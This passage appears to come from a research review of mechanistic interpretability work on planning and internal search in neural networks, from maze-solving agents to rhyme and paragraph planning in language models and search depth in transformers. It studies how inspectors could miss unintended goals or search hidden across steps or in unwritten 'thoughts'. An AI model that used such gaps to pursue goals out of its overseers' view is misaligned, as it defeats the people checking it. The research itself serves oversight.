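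The edit to channel 55 probably works similarly, by making the later layers respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. So the network's target can be replaced as long as the new target is another location. Nobody has made this agent avoid cheese, or collect something else, by editing what it stores. Before the results came out, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project and writes online as TurnTrout, invited forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One reader gave about a 12% chance that any edit more ambitious than changing where the agent perceives the cheese could change its aim without damaging its maze-solving.

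The corner goal is harder to edit. The researchers computed a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version that had a reachable square further up in the top right. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that separate parts of the network handle the two goals. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context and represents them redundantly, in many places.

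### A target without a known search

None of these experiments tested for search. Mini and colleagues found where the network stores the position of the cheese and showed that this stored position affects its moves. It is still unknown how the network turns a position and a set of walls into a move such as "go left".

The mazes also don't settle whether the network searches. They have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares and the agent has no alternatives to compare. Search could still help at a fork, where the agent has to find out which branch leads to the cheese. But a simple rule would also work, because repeatedly closing off every dead end that contains neither the agent nor the cheese eventually leaves only the route. This procedure never scores a plan, and it would work for any target position written into it. Nobody has shown whether the network does anything like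 this.

This agent has part of what the earlier list calls *replacement*, but there is no evidence of *comparison*. It resembles the thermostat with a dial, although it is far better at reaching its target. Finding a goal that can be moved therefore doesn't show that a network is searching. The Sokoban results are the reverse case.

### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

Another project, Michael Ivanitskiy's *Understanding Search in Transformers*, aims to find, understand and retarget the search process inside transformer networks. The model receives each maze as text, with the open connections between neighbouring squares listed in random order, followed by a start and a target. It then has to write out the path one square at a time.

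Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained linear probes on the activations at a single position, the marker just before the path. In their best model, the probes reconstructed most of the maze's walls from the second layer. So the model had turned a shuffled list into a map before it wrote the first step. They also found an attention head that, at each square of the path, attends mainly to the squares one open step away.

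One small model had trained only on mazes without forks. On mazes with forks, it ended its path at the target 94.5% of the time, but only 37.5% of its paths stayed in the open passages, and the rest went through walls. It used its target but mostly failed to find a legal route there. A larger model that had trained on forks ended at the target in 99.2% of the same mazes, and 84.0% of its paths were legal. It did worst on the first step, which it got right 86.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a random later step before the end. The first step is where a model would most need to have worked out the route in advance, because it can't follow a corridor until it has chosen one.

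The probe results are correlational, and attempts to change the model's behaviour through such probes had failed. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features that represent single connections in the maze. When they switched one on, the model often wrote a path through a passage that did not exist.

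Switching features off worked less well. One of the two models could not be tested this way because it failed on mazes with more connections than it had seen in training. That model represented each connection with two features, one specific to the connection and one general. Spies and colleagues think this is why editing along a probe's single direction had not worked before, even though a probe can decode the map correctly.

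A map describes the maze as it is now and contains no future steps, so on its own it isn't look-ahead. These experiments show that the models build an internal picture of their problem and rely on it, which any search would probably need. The two papers don't show how the models get from this picture to a path, though the models may use the kind of search the project was looking for.

### If an inspector expects one objective

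An inspector using the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer might look for one component that holds the goal. In the cheese network, the inspector would probably find the 11 channels and report that the goal is cheese. Predictions based on that report would be wrong in 28.6% of the mazes where the agent has to choose.

A search for goals that stopped at the first clear result would have found the harmless goal, the cheese, and missed the one that matters most, the corner. The trainers wanted the agent to reach the cheese, and the network's representation of the cheese's position is easy to see and fairly easy to edit. The corner is the unintended goal, and the researchers never found a channel that represents it. They could influence it only with a vector that worked in one direction. This is one network, so unintended goals may not be harder to find in general.

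Removing a goal would be just as difficult, because an inspector who disabled channel 55 would leave ten other cheese channels intact, as well as the ones that Mini and colleagues infer exist but did not find.

Few people seem to have expected the maze-solving network to have a single objective. TurnTrout's questionnaire asked whether it had a "single mesa objective" that it planned over, several context-dependent goals, or something weirder. One reader put the probability of a single objective at 0.5%, and another wrote that a single objective would be surprising.

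The mixture could come from this particular training, which rarely made the agent choose between the cheese and the corner. An agent that often had to choose might learn a less mixed goal, and the CoinRun result supports that. However, networks trained with cheese in larger regions, up to 15 squares across, were still more likely to go for the cheese when it was near the corner. Larger networks on harder tasks might also differ, but these experiments don't show in which direction.

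The cheese agent is a useful test case for the warning scheme because it competently pursues something its trainers did not intend, without deceiving anyone. A check for search might clear it, which would be correct about deception but no reassurance about its goals. An inspector might also look for a compact objective and find nothing, but could not tell from that whether the network had no goals or several.

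## Do language models plan the end of a line before writing it?

A language model is trained only to assign a probability to each possible next word, but two facts about this training suggest that anticipating later text is also useful to it.

One reason a language model might plan ahead is that people wrote most of the text it learns from, and people usually have in mind what they want to say. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is "an" because the word after it is "accountant". A model that works out the noun first will predict the article better.

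The other is that training scores the model's predictions at every position, and attention heads let later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. If a computation at the end of one line of verse helps to predict the end of the next, gradient descent will tend to strengthen it, even if it doesn't help to predict the very next word. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that calls this "pre-caching" and contrasts it with "breadcrumbs", where activations that help with the next word happen to help with later words too.

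The pressure to plan may still be weak. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that a model trained to predict existing text always continues the real text. If the model gives "an" too low a probability before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is as easy to predict as ever. The mistake affects only the prediction of "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from the wrong article, which might teach it to plan more.

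### One couplet, traced backwards

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could produce this by improvising, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. The researchers expected that. They thought features for the sound and features for the meaning would meet at the end of the line and together favour "rabbit". Their attribution graph, traced back from "rabbit", instead ran through the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

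1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with sounds such as "eet", "it" and "et".
2. These activate features for two whole words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. The word features promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line, and those raise the probability of "rabbit".

The researchers then tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also inject a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, and get a line that ended in "green" although it doesn't rhyme. In tests on 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the line 70% of the time, according to the comparison in Jacopin (2026), *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*

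They then repeated the intervention at one position in the text at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". It changed the last word only when applied at the line break. This is useful evidence of planning because an intervention that merely made "green" more likely should work at least as well near the end of the line, where the model is about to choose the word.

The middle of the line changed too. "Like a starving" leads up to "rabbit", and "a powerful" leads up to "habit". This is look-ahead, since the feature at the line break represented a future word and influenced the choice of words several places before it.

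It is less clear whether this planning is search. The model had two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once, and it used "habit" when the researchers removed "rabbit". This could happen because the candidates compete, or because the model settles on one word and falls back on the next most likely rhyme. A better test of comparison would be to strengthen "habit" gradually, leaving "rabbit" unchanged, and look for the point at which the line switches. The graph also shows no objective that ranks the two words, only features that are active to different degrees.

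The features used in planning are ordinary word features. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, including misspellings. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found the same in other models, whose planning features seem to represent a word wherever that word is relevant. An inspector therefore can't detect planning by watching a fixed list of "planning features". A word's feature indicates a plan when it is active before the word has appeared. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* suggests a live detector that would flag features promoting words absent from the text so far.

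### How much one couplet can show

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their replacement model lacks features for some planned words, and their attribution graphs can't show which. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call existence proofs, and they say the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect.

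The interventions may also put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, because the researchers usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. The experiments are more convincing because the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring what changing them did.

The biggest limitation is that Claude is a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on it. Five other groups or individuals have looked for the same thing in models whose weights anyone can download.

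### Forward and backward planning

Most of this later work separates two parts of planning, forward and backward. In forward planning, the model represents a word before reaching it, and that representation later causes the model to write the word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned one.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well have an "Austin" feature active at "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. This is forward planning, which does not amount to look-ahead on its own. Backward planning would also require the feature to cause the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model can easily predict that word without knowing the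 capital.

Rhyme makes memory and planning harder to tell apart. The first line fixes the sound that the second must match, so a model that keeps the sound "-ight" active may only be remembering something it has read. Choosing a particular word, such as "rabbit", or choosing earlier words that lead up to it, takes more than memory. Several experiments below change a rhyme sound, so their results could reflect either memory or planning.

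### A small model that improvises

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses the strictest test. A feature counts as planning for a later word, the target, if it promotes the target and if suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word between the next word and the target, and removes the target from the output. The researchers ran this test on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, using the same line about the carrot.

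The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no feature passed the test. The researchers inspected the roughly 26,000 features behind the word "habit" and found one group that responds to sounds like "et" and another that responds to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise like this. The evidence comes from a single poem, though.

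The same study also included 60 short programming tasks, all of which the instruction-tuned version of the model (given further training to follow requests) could solve. The method classified 13 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation. It couldn't classify the other 36, often because the supposed target already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

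In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python, that takes a comma after the list's name and then an instruction containing "1", since Python counts from 0. Just before the model wrote the comma, a feature promoting "1" was active. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. This looks like a short backward plan, because the comma is only useful if the instruction follows.

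Another case is less convincing. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and the study traces the plan for the "2" in that formula to the word "find" in the instructions. But a transformer processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, and "find" appears to come before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers, so a feature there could hardly be a plan for the formula. Perhaps the feature promotes "2" for some other reason, and suppressing it disturbs the program enough for the feature to pass the test.

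On this task, the base model, which had no instruction training, had active features for both "2" and "-". The "-" belongs to a wrong formula, which the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed the features for "-", it wrote the right one. Apart from "rabbit" and "habit", this is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing comparison, because one model represented two incompatible continuations and weakening one led it to write the other. The base model solved all 11 tasks that the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned model planned. The study concludes that instruction tuning refines planning without creating it, though the planned tasks may also have been harder.

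### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion, that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism" present in models with one billion parameters or more. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

Their method needs no replacement model. They took 10 rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. For a pair of families, they averaged the tested model's activations at the end of the first lines in each family, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single position in a single layer should push the model from one rhyme to the other.

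When steered towards a new rhyme, all but the weakest models produced it about as often as they had produced the right rhyme without steering. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "reddish brick" with a line ending in "every trick". When it was steered towards "-ain", its most likely ending was "sun and rain".

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. If the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, the model should often choose a word from the right rhyme family. Every model did so more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the old one.

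Maar and colleagues also asked questions with one-word answers, half of which take "an" and half "a". Steering the models at the question mark towards an answer like "heart" made all 23 of them write "a" more often and "an" less often. Because the article comes before the noun, this is backward planning over a distance of one word.

The rhyme result has a weakness similar to the problem with the cheese channels in the maze network. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Changing the activations there may make the later layers respond as if the line had ended in "pain" instead of "brick". The model would then rhyme with "pain", much as the maze agent ran to where the cheese appeared to be. That would show only that the model uses the first line to write the second, which is not in dispute. An effect from steering at the line break would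 be closer to the finding in Claude, but it was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The test with the missing first line is better evidence because it shows that the second line's wording leans towards its rhyme, but it doesn't show when the leaning starts. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line carried between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in the four couplets examined. They attend to it throughout the second line but usually affect the choice of word only near the end. Choosing words to fit a rhyme two or three words ahead is still planning, but over a much shorter distance than in Claude.

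### Rhymes without preparation in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses attribution graphs, as Lindsey and colleagues did, to study five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It first tests them on sentences like the one about the accountant. Every model usually wrote "a" where "a" was right, but only the largest reliably wrote "an" where "an" was right, and the two smallest never did.

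Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained when told that there were five and four had left, but they would still write "there are 1 dog". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had features for words like "accountant" active before the article. When the researchers multiplied these features by five in cases the models got wrong, the models wrote "an" much more often. Setting the features to zero in cases the models got right made them write "an" less often. Both changes mattered only for "an". Since "a" is much more common, a model can usually write it without using the noun.

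The "accountant" feature might directly make "an" more likely, through some accident of how the model stores the two words, without any reasoning from noun to article. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, and the effect mostly vanished. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, including some for saying "a" or "an".

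Couplets were harder, and the largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time when given 985 first lines. The graphs show little sign that it has planned a rhyme when it starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "almost at the end of a line of poetry" become active, attention heads attend to the end of the first line, and its rhyme sound carries over into the second.

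The researchers then weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate compared with their normal 60%. This meets the study's definition of forward planning, but the models could also just be remembering a sound.

The test found little evidence of backward planning. Steering changed the middle of the line, but the steered model was just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original wording as from the wording it had produced under steering. When the researchers kept the new wording and stopped steering, the model went back to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

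In a few couplets, a feature for a specific word did activate in the largest model slightly before that word, often in a set phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers added such features while the models continued simple children's stories, larger models more often built a whole phrase around the word, although the effect depended on how strongly the feature was added. The researchers call these candidates for "local planning", over a phrase rather than a line.

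### Readable in many models, used in few

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the line break specifically. They tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and distinguished the information a probe can read at the line break from the information the model uses.

Linear probes were trained to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly beat probes on the first word of the new line. The margin grew with model size, from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one, but it wasn't distinguishable from zero in most of the smaller Qwen and Llama models. The rhyme was on average about eight places past the line break. In a control on ordinary text, probes predicted the word eight places ahead no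 better than word frequencies alone.

However, the model may not use information that can be read from its activations. The line break might contain the sound of the previous word simply because attention heads copy it there, with no later computation using it. To test this, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word of the first line in the early layers redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30, the effect moved to the line break, where it peaked at 63% of completions. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90% of this peak.

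No other model behaved this way. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word of the first line worked at every layer, and patching the line break did almost nothing. These models go back to the rhyme word each time they use it. The finding for Gemma rests on only five pairs of prompts, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But steering on a larger set gave the same pattern, and Maar and colleagues had independently found that Gemma 3 27B responds at the line break.

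Even in Gemma, this shows only that the rhyme information has moved before the second line begins, not that the model has chosen a word. Ma and Rui add that the representation might influence the output only when someone inserts it artificially.

In the last of these studies, the effect of an intervention depended heavily on its position in the text. Éric Jacopin ran the "suppress one word, inject another" test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One poem's final line began "And found a hidden passage", and the model had only the last word left to add, a rhyme for "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" words and injected "around". The probability of "around" rose to 0.46 when the intervention was at the last position, but stayed near 0.00000005 at every other position.

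The paper's first version presented this as a replication of Claude's planning site. A correction in July 2026 withdrew that claim, because in these models the intervention works at the final position in the prompt, where the model chooses the rhyme word itself, and has no effect at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires the planned word to lie at least two places ahead, so the result isn't planning by that definition. The result fits the earlier finding that Gemma 2 2B improvises.

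Jacopin also reports that both models "search" but only the deeper one, which has 26 layers to the other's 16, "commits". "Search" means that rhyming words appear in the middle layers, which isn't evidence that the network compares them. "Commits" means that those words last through to the output, whereas they fade earlier in the shallower model. The paper now describes the depth threshold for committing as a hypothesis, because it compares only two models and they differ in much besides depth.

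### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What it tests in rhymes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing word features at the line break | Changes the ending and the words before it; planned words found in about half of poems |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma 2 2B | Suppressing a later word's feature must change the next word and a word in between, and remove the later word | No planning in one couplet |
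| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Steering the sound at the end of the first line; completing the second line without the first | Forward and backward planning in all, weaker in small models |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | Steering rhyme features; comparing the old and new wording | Forward planning from 8 billion; little backward |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | Patching at the line break | An effect in one model |
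| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Injecting a word feature at each position | An effect only where the model writes the rhyme |

Much of the disagreement is about whether to call the same behaviour planning. Suppose the rhyme has no effect on most of a line, but three words from the end the model attends to the first line's ending and steers towards a rhyme. Maar and colleagues would count it as a planner, because its last few words lean towards the rhyme. Ma and Rui would find no planning site at the line break. The result of the strictest test would depend on whether a single feature for the final word was responsible. The Qwen graphs show roughly this behaviour, and perhaps most of the 23 models do the same.

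The two tests of backward planning also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues hide the first line, so the wording of the second is the only clue to the rhyme, and any result above chance counts as evidence of planning. The Qwen study seems to leave the first line in view, since the unsteered model goes back to the old rhyme. It also keeps steering the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two wordings, which leaves the wording little to add. A model that prepares only weakly for the rhyme could therefore pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail the Qwen study's. The steering methods differ too. Maar and colleagues shift the whole set of activations, while the Qwen study changes individual features, and its rule for finding them misses some of the relevant ones.

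The two studies' results on articles are closer than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues measured the effect of steering and found that steering towards a noun shifts the article in every model. The Qwen study measured whether models choose the right article unaided, and found that smaller models already have the same sort of mechanism but that it is too weak to overcome the habit of writing "a". Read literally, the strictest test can't count this case, because it requires a change in some word between the next word and the target, and no word stands between "an" and "accountant".

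Jacopin's negative results probably have a similar cause. Jacopin tried six methods of steering and patching, and none redirected the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, although a very similar method worked for Maar and colleagues in many models. Jacopin applied the averaged difference at the final position and looked for a specific word, whereas Maar and colleagues applied it at the rhyme word and accepted any word from the right rhyme family.

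There is good evidence that, in many language models, an upcoming noun influences the article before it, and that these models prepare for a rhyme a few words ahead. Clear evidence that a model chooses a specific ending before it begins the line comes from one closed model.

### Does planning grow with size?

Correct use of "an", rhyming, and how well a probe can read the coming rhyme all improve steadily with model size. Use of the line break doesn't follow size as neatly, since it appears in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B but not in Llama 3.1 70B. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma. Its architecture or training might matter more than its size.

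The Sokoban agents are stronger evidence for the same point. Their network is roughly one ten-thousandth the size of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet its plans reach dozens of steps ahead. It learned to plan because most of its reward depended on planning. A language model loses very little by failing to plan a rhyme, so it should learn to do so only after it has run out of easier ways to improve. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* proposes this explanation for its results, and the explanation also fits Maar and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models score higher on planning than their base versions.

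Language models may learn to plan separately for different tasks. The Qwen study found different circuits for articles and for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found different attention heads for rhymes and for answers. A large model may plan well on common tasks where planning helps and not at all on others. That would make it hard to detect when planning first appears, since finding no planning in couplets would not show whether the model plans when writing code. These studies also set no upper limit on planning ability, because the open models in them are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

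### Plans for the next paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues looked for plans at the scale of a paragraph rather than a rhyme, mostly in Llama 3.2 3B. They took the model's activations at the blank line between two paragraphs and tried to read the next paragraph from them in two ways. The simpler way was to insert the activations into a copy of the model that was given no other text and let the copy write. The other was to train a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of a paragraph, which a separate program turned back into words.

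They scored the results by similarity to the paragraph the model had really written:

| What the method had to work with | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Activations from the blank line, inserted into a copy | 0.43 |
| The first five word fragments of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations from the blank line, through the trained map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

So the activations at the break reveal about as much of the next paragraph as its first five word fragments would. The trained map recovered the general subject in 76% of cases, compared with 4% with no information about the paragraph, but it seldom recovered the details. The copy was more erratic, though it sometimes got details right that the map missed.

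This is evidence of representation but not strong evidence of planning. The prompts specified what to write and listed topics to include, so the model's activations at the break could be carrying over part of those instructions. Inserting the activations into a copy of the model can make it write a paragraph on the right subject, but the original model may not rely on them, since it can attend to its instructions at any time. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open whether it does rely on them.

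The researchers had little success predicting further ahead. They trained a similar map to recover an outline of the whole text from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The recovered outlines had at least a loosely related subject in 61% of cases, but only 24% shared even basic details with the real ones.

They also checked when the next topic becomes readable, using Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of topics. Text decoded from the last words of the first paragraph had a similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 just after it. The model seems to gather what it needs for a paragraph when it gets there, as Claude did with its rhyme at the line break. Sampling the activations in the middle of a paragraph would have revealed almost nothing about the next topic, although the prompt had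 already specified that topic.

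## How much search fits in one pass, and how much is written out?

The Sokoban agents plan dozens of steps ahead with a network that runs the same three layers repeatedly, and they can get extra runs by standing still. A transformer can't rerun its layers within a forward pass, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. For example, the obvious way to find a person's great-grandmother in a shuffled list of mothers and daughters is to look up the person's mother, then grandmother, then great-grandmother. Each lookup needs the result of the previous one, so if each takes one layer, six layers can go back at most six generations.

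A transformer's layers don't share weights, so it also has to learn the lookup separately in every layer that uses it. NicholasKees and janus suspect this discourages algorithms that repeat a subroutine many times.

A language model can get around both limits by writing down its intermediate steps. Each word it writes takes another forward pass through the same weights, and later passes can use the earlier words. Search can therefore happen inside a pass, in the text, or partly in each.

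### One level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, analyzed a small transformer that finds paths through trees of 16 nodes. The model has six layers with one attention head each. It receives the tree's connections, then a goal and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

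The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the tree contains the connections A→B, B→C, C→G and A→D, and the model has to get from A to G:

1. The first layer copies the start of each connection to the position of its end, so the position of the G in "C→G" now also holds C. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the model will choose its next step.
2. The second layer looks for a connection that ends in G and copies its start, C, to the last position.
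3. The third layer does the same for C and finds B.
4. The fourth layer finds A, where the model already is, and the climb stops. The model writes B.

The first layer only prepares the list, so a network with L layers can climb L − 1 levels this way, which is five here. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level the head should have reached. If the account is right, the swap should make no difference. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

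For longer paths, the model uses positions that carry no useful information, such as commas, as working memory. It climbs from the goal at the last position and from other nodes at these positions, and the final layers join the partial paths. Patching these positions with activations from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little at five, but it hurt performance considerably on longer ones. As a fallback, the model favors a next node that has branches of its own, since a dead end that isn't the goal is always wrong.

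This is good evidence of look-ahead, because the model represents later steps and uses them to choose the next one. It is a weaker example of internal search, because every node in a tree has only one parent. Climbing from the goal therefore never involves a choice, and the model is mostly looking up the only route.

### Every node at once

A search has to make choices when a node can have several parents. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal, using graphs with one-way connections and no loops. They measured difficulty by how many steps the model must look ahead to find the goal or rule out the other branches.

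The results depended heavily on the training examples. Randomly generated problems usually need only one or two steps, and a model trained on them did badly on problems that needed more. A model trained on a mixture where every depth was equally common and shortcuts did not work was nearly perfect. A model trained on problems of at most 12 steps also managed 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

Saparov and colleagues then traced which attention links mattered and what information they carried. They concluded that the model works on every node in parallel. The position for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. Because the merged sets have already grown in earlier layers, the search distance can double with each layer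 instead of growing by one step.

Computing the set of nodes reachable from each node comes closer to internal search. The model can then give each neighbour of the current node a yes-or-no score, based on whether the goal is in that neighbour's set, and choose accordingly. But the activations need only contain these sets, not routes, so a probe trained to read candidate routes might find nothing.

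The task was harder to learn on larger graphs, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier, but the model still struggled as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training won't give future transformers a robust ability to search. That forecast is broad for evidence from small models trained from scratch on one kind of puzzle.

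### How far a given depth could reach

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) worked out what such doubling makes possible. They start from depth-first search, which follows connections to unvisited nodes and goes back a step whenever it runs out of them. Their transformer writes this search out one node at a time. Before each move, it checks which unvisited neighbours can reach the target within a fixed number of steps and goes to one of those if there are any. Otherwise, it makes an ordinary depth-first move.

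They prove that for every k of at least 3, some transformer with k layers can do this with a look-ahead horizon of

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. With six layers, the horizon is 1 + 2³ = 9. The first layer sets up the records, and the second works out what each node can reach in one step. The third, fourth and fifth layers double that to two, four and eight steps, and the sixth chooses the move. A neighbour within eight steps of the target is at most nine steps from it when counted from the current node. Climbing one level per layer, as in the tree model, takes six layers only five steps. With eight layers the horizon is 33, and with twelve it is 513.

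The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also assumes that every position can attend to every other, whereas a position in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The activation vector at each position has to grow in proportion to the number of nodes. The look-ahead is a yes-or-no test, so the model may pick a neighbour that reaches the target by a longer route than necessary. Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that a longer horizon makes the whole search exponentially faster.

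The paper proves a result about training, but only for a two-layer model without the extra look-ahead and with the first layer fixed in advance. It also notes that large trained models seem to search approximately, using heuristics, while its own construction searches exactly.

### What training finds by itself

The gap between what a network could do and what it learns is large. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre. The model is given the end of one branch as its target and has to name the first node on the way there. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole branch to do better than guessing. Training scored only the node it named, and each model was trained on branches of a single length.

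| Setting | Greatest depth, in steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples but not fine-tuned | 7 |
| The best fine-tuned models, on branches longer than those they trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the most the researchers tried |

These figures are generous because Xu and colleagues counted a depth as reached if the model did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. The eight-layer network here reached 3 steps, compared with the 33-step horizon that the formula above gives for eight layers under looser conditions. More layers, more attention heads and longer lists of activations didn't help.

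The models seem to be limited by whether they can discover the method. Those trained on branches of six, seven or eight steps never got beyond guessing, but those trained on five steps could then handle eight. Each extra step only repeats the same operation, so a model that has learned the method can apply it to longer branches. Learning only part of the method doesn't improve a model's score, so gradient descent has nothing to build on. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this obstacle in 2019.

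This also explains why the graph models of Saparov and colleagues looked so much further ahead. Their training mixed easy and hard problems, so a model could learn on the easy ones first. Ordinary text probably contains a similar mixture, which would make the limits in the table too low for language models in general. GPT-5.4 had ordinary training and still managed only seven steps, but the researchers couldn't fine-tune it, so they treat seven as a lower bound.

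The table measures how long a chain the models can follow more than how much they can compare routes. Each node outside the centre of a star has one predecessor, so a model that works back from the target never has to choose between routes. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the path back from the target when there were three or more branches. When the fine-tuned models made mistakes on longer branches, they mostly chose nodes on the correct branch, which would be expected if they had worked back from the target and stopped too soon.

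Xu and colleagues conclude, encouragingly for oversight, that if models can't discover long chains of planning inside a pass, people may have to teach those chains explicitly or the models may have to write them out, where an overseer can read them.

### Search with almost nothing inside

Writing out intermediate steps lets even a very small network search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that finds paths through trees by writing one node at a time.

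Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer model goes further, because it can search graphs with loops and dead ends. One attention head finds the connections that lead out of the current node and cancels the nodes already in the written trace. A second, weaker head always favors going back a step, but it determines the move only when no unvisited node remains. In an experiment with 16-node graphs, the trained version eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test positions.

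Each of those passes computes only where the model can go next and whether it has been there before, without looking ahead. Someone who inspected the network at any single step would find no future states and no comparison of plans, and could reasonably certify it as free of internal search. But the network and its text together explore every branch they can reach until they find the target.

Intermediate steps don't have to be readable either. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a training method in which a model computes several hidden "thoughts" about later positions before it chooses the next word. These thoughts take more computation than an ordinary forward pass and never become text. The method raised accuracy on standard nine-by-nine Sudoku puzzles from 15% to 35%. If developers widely adopt such methods, a model could run a search too long for one pass without writing it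 out.

### Deep search that hardly affects the move

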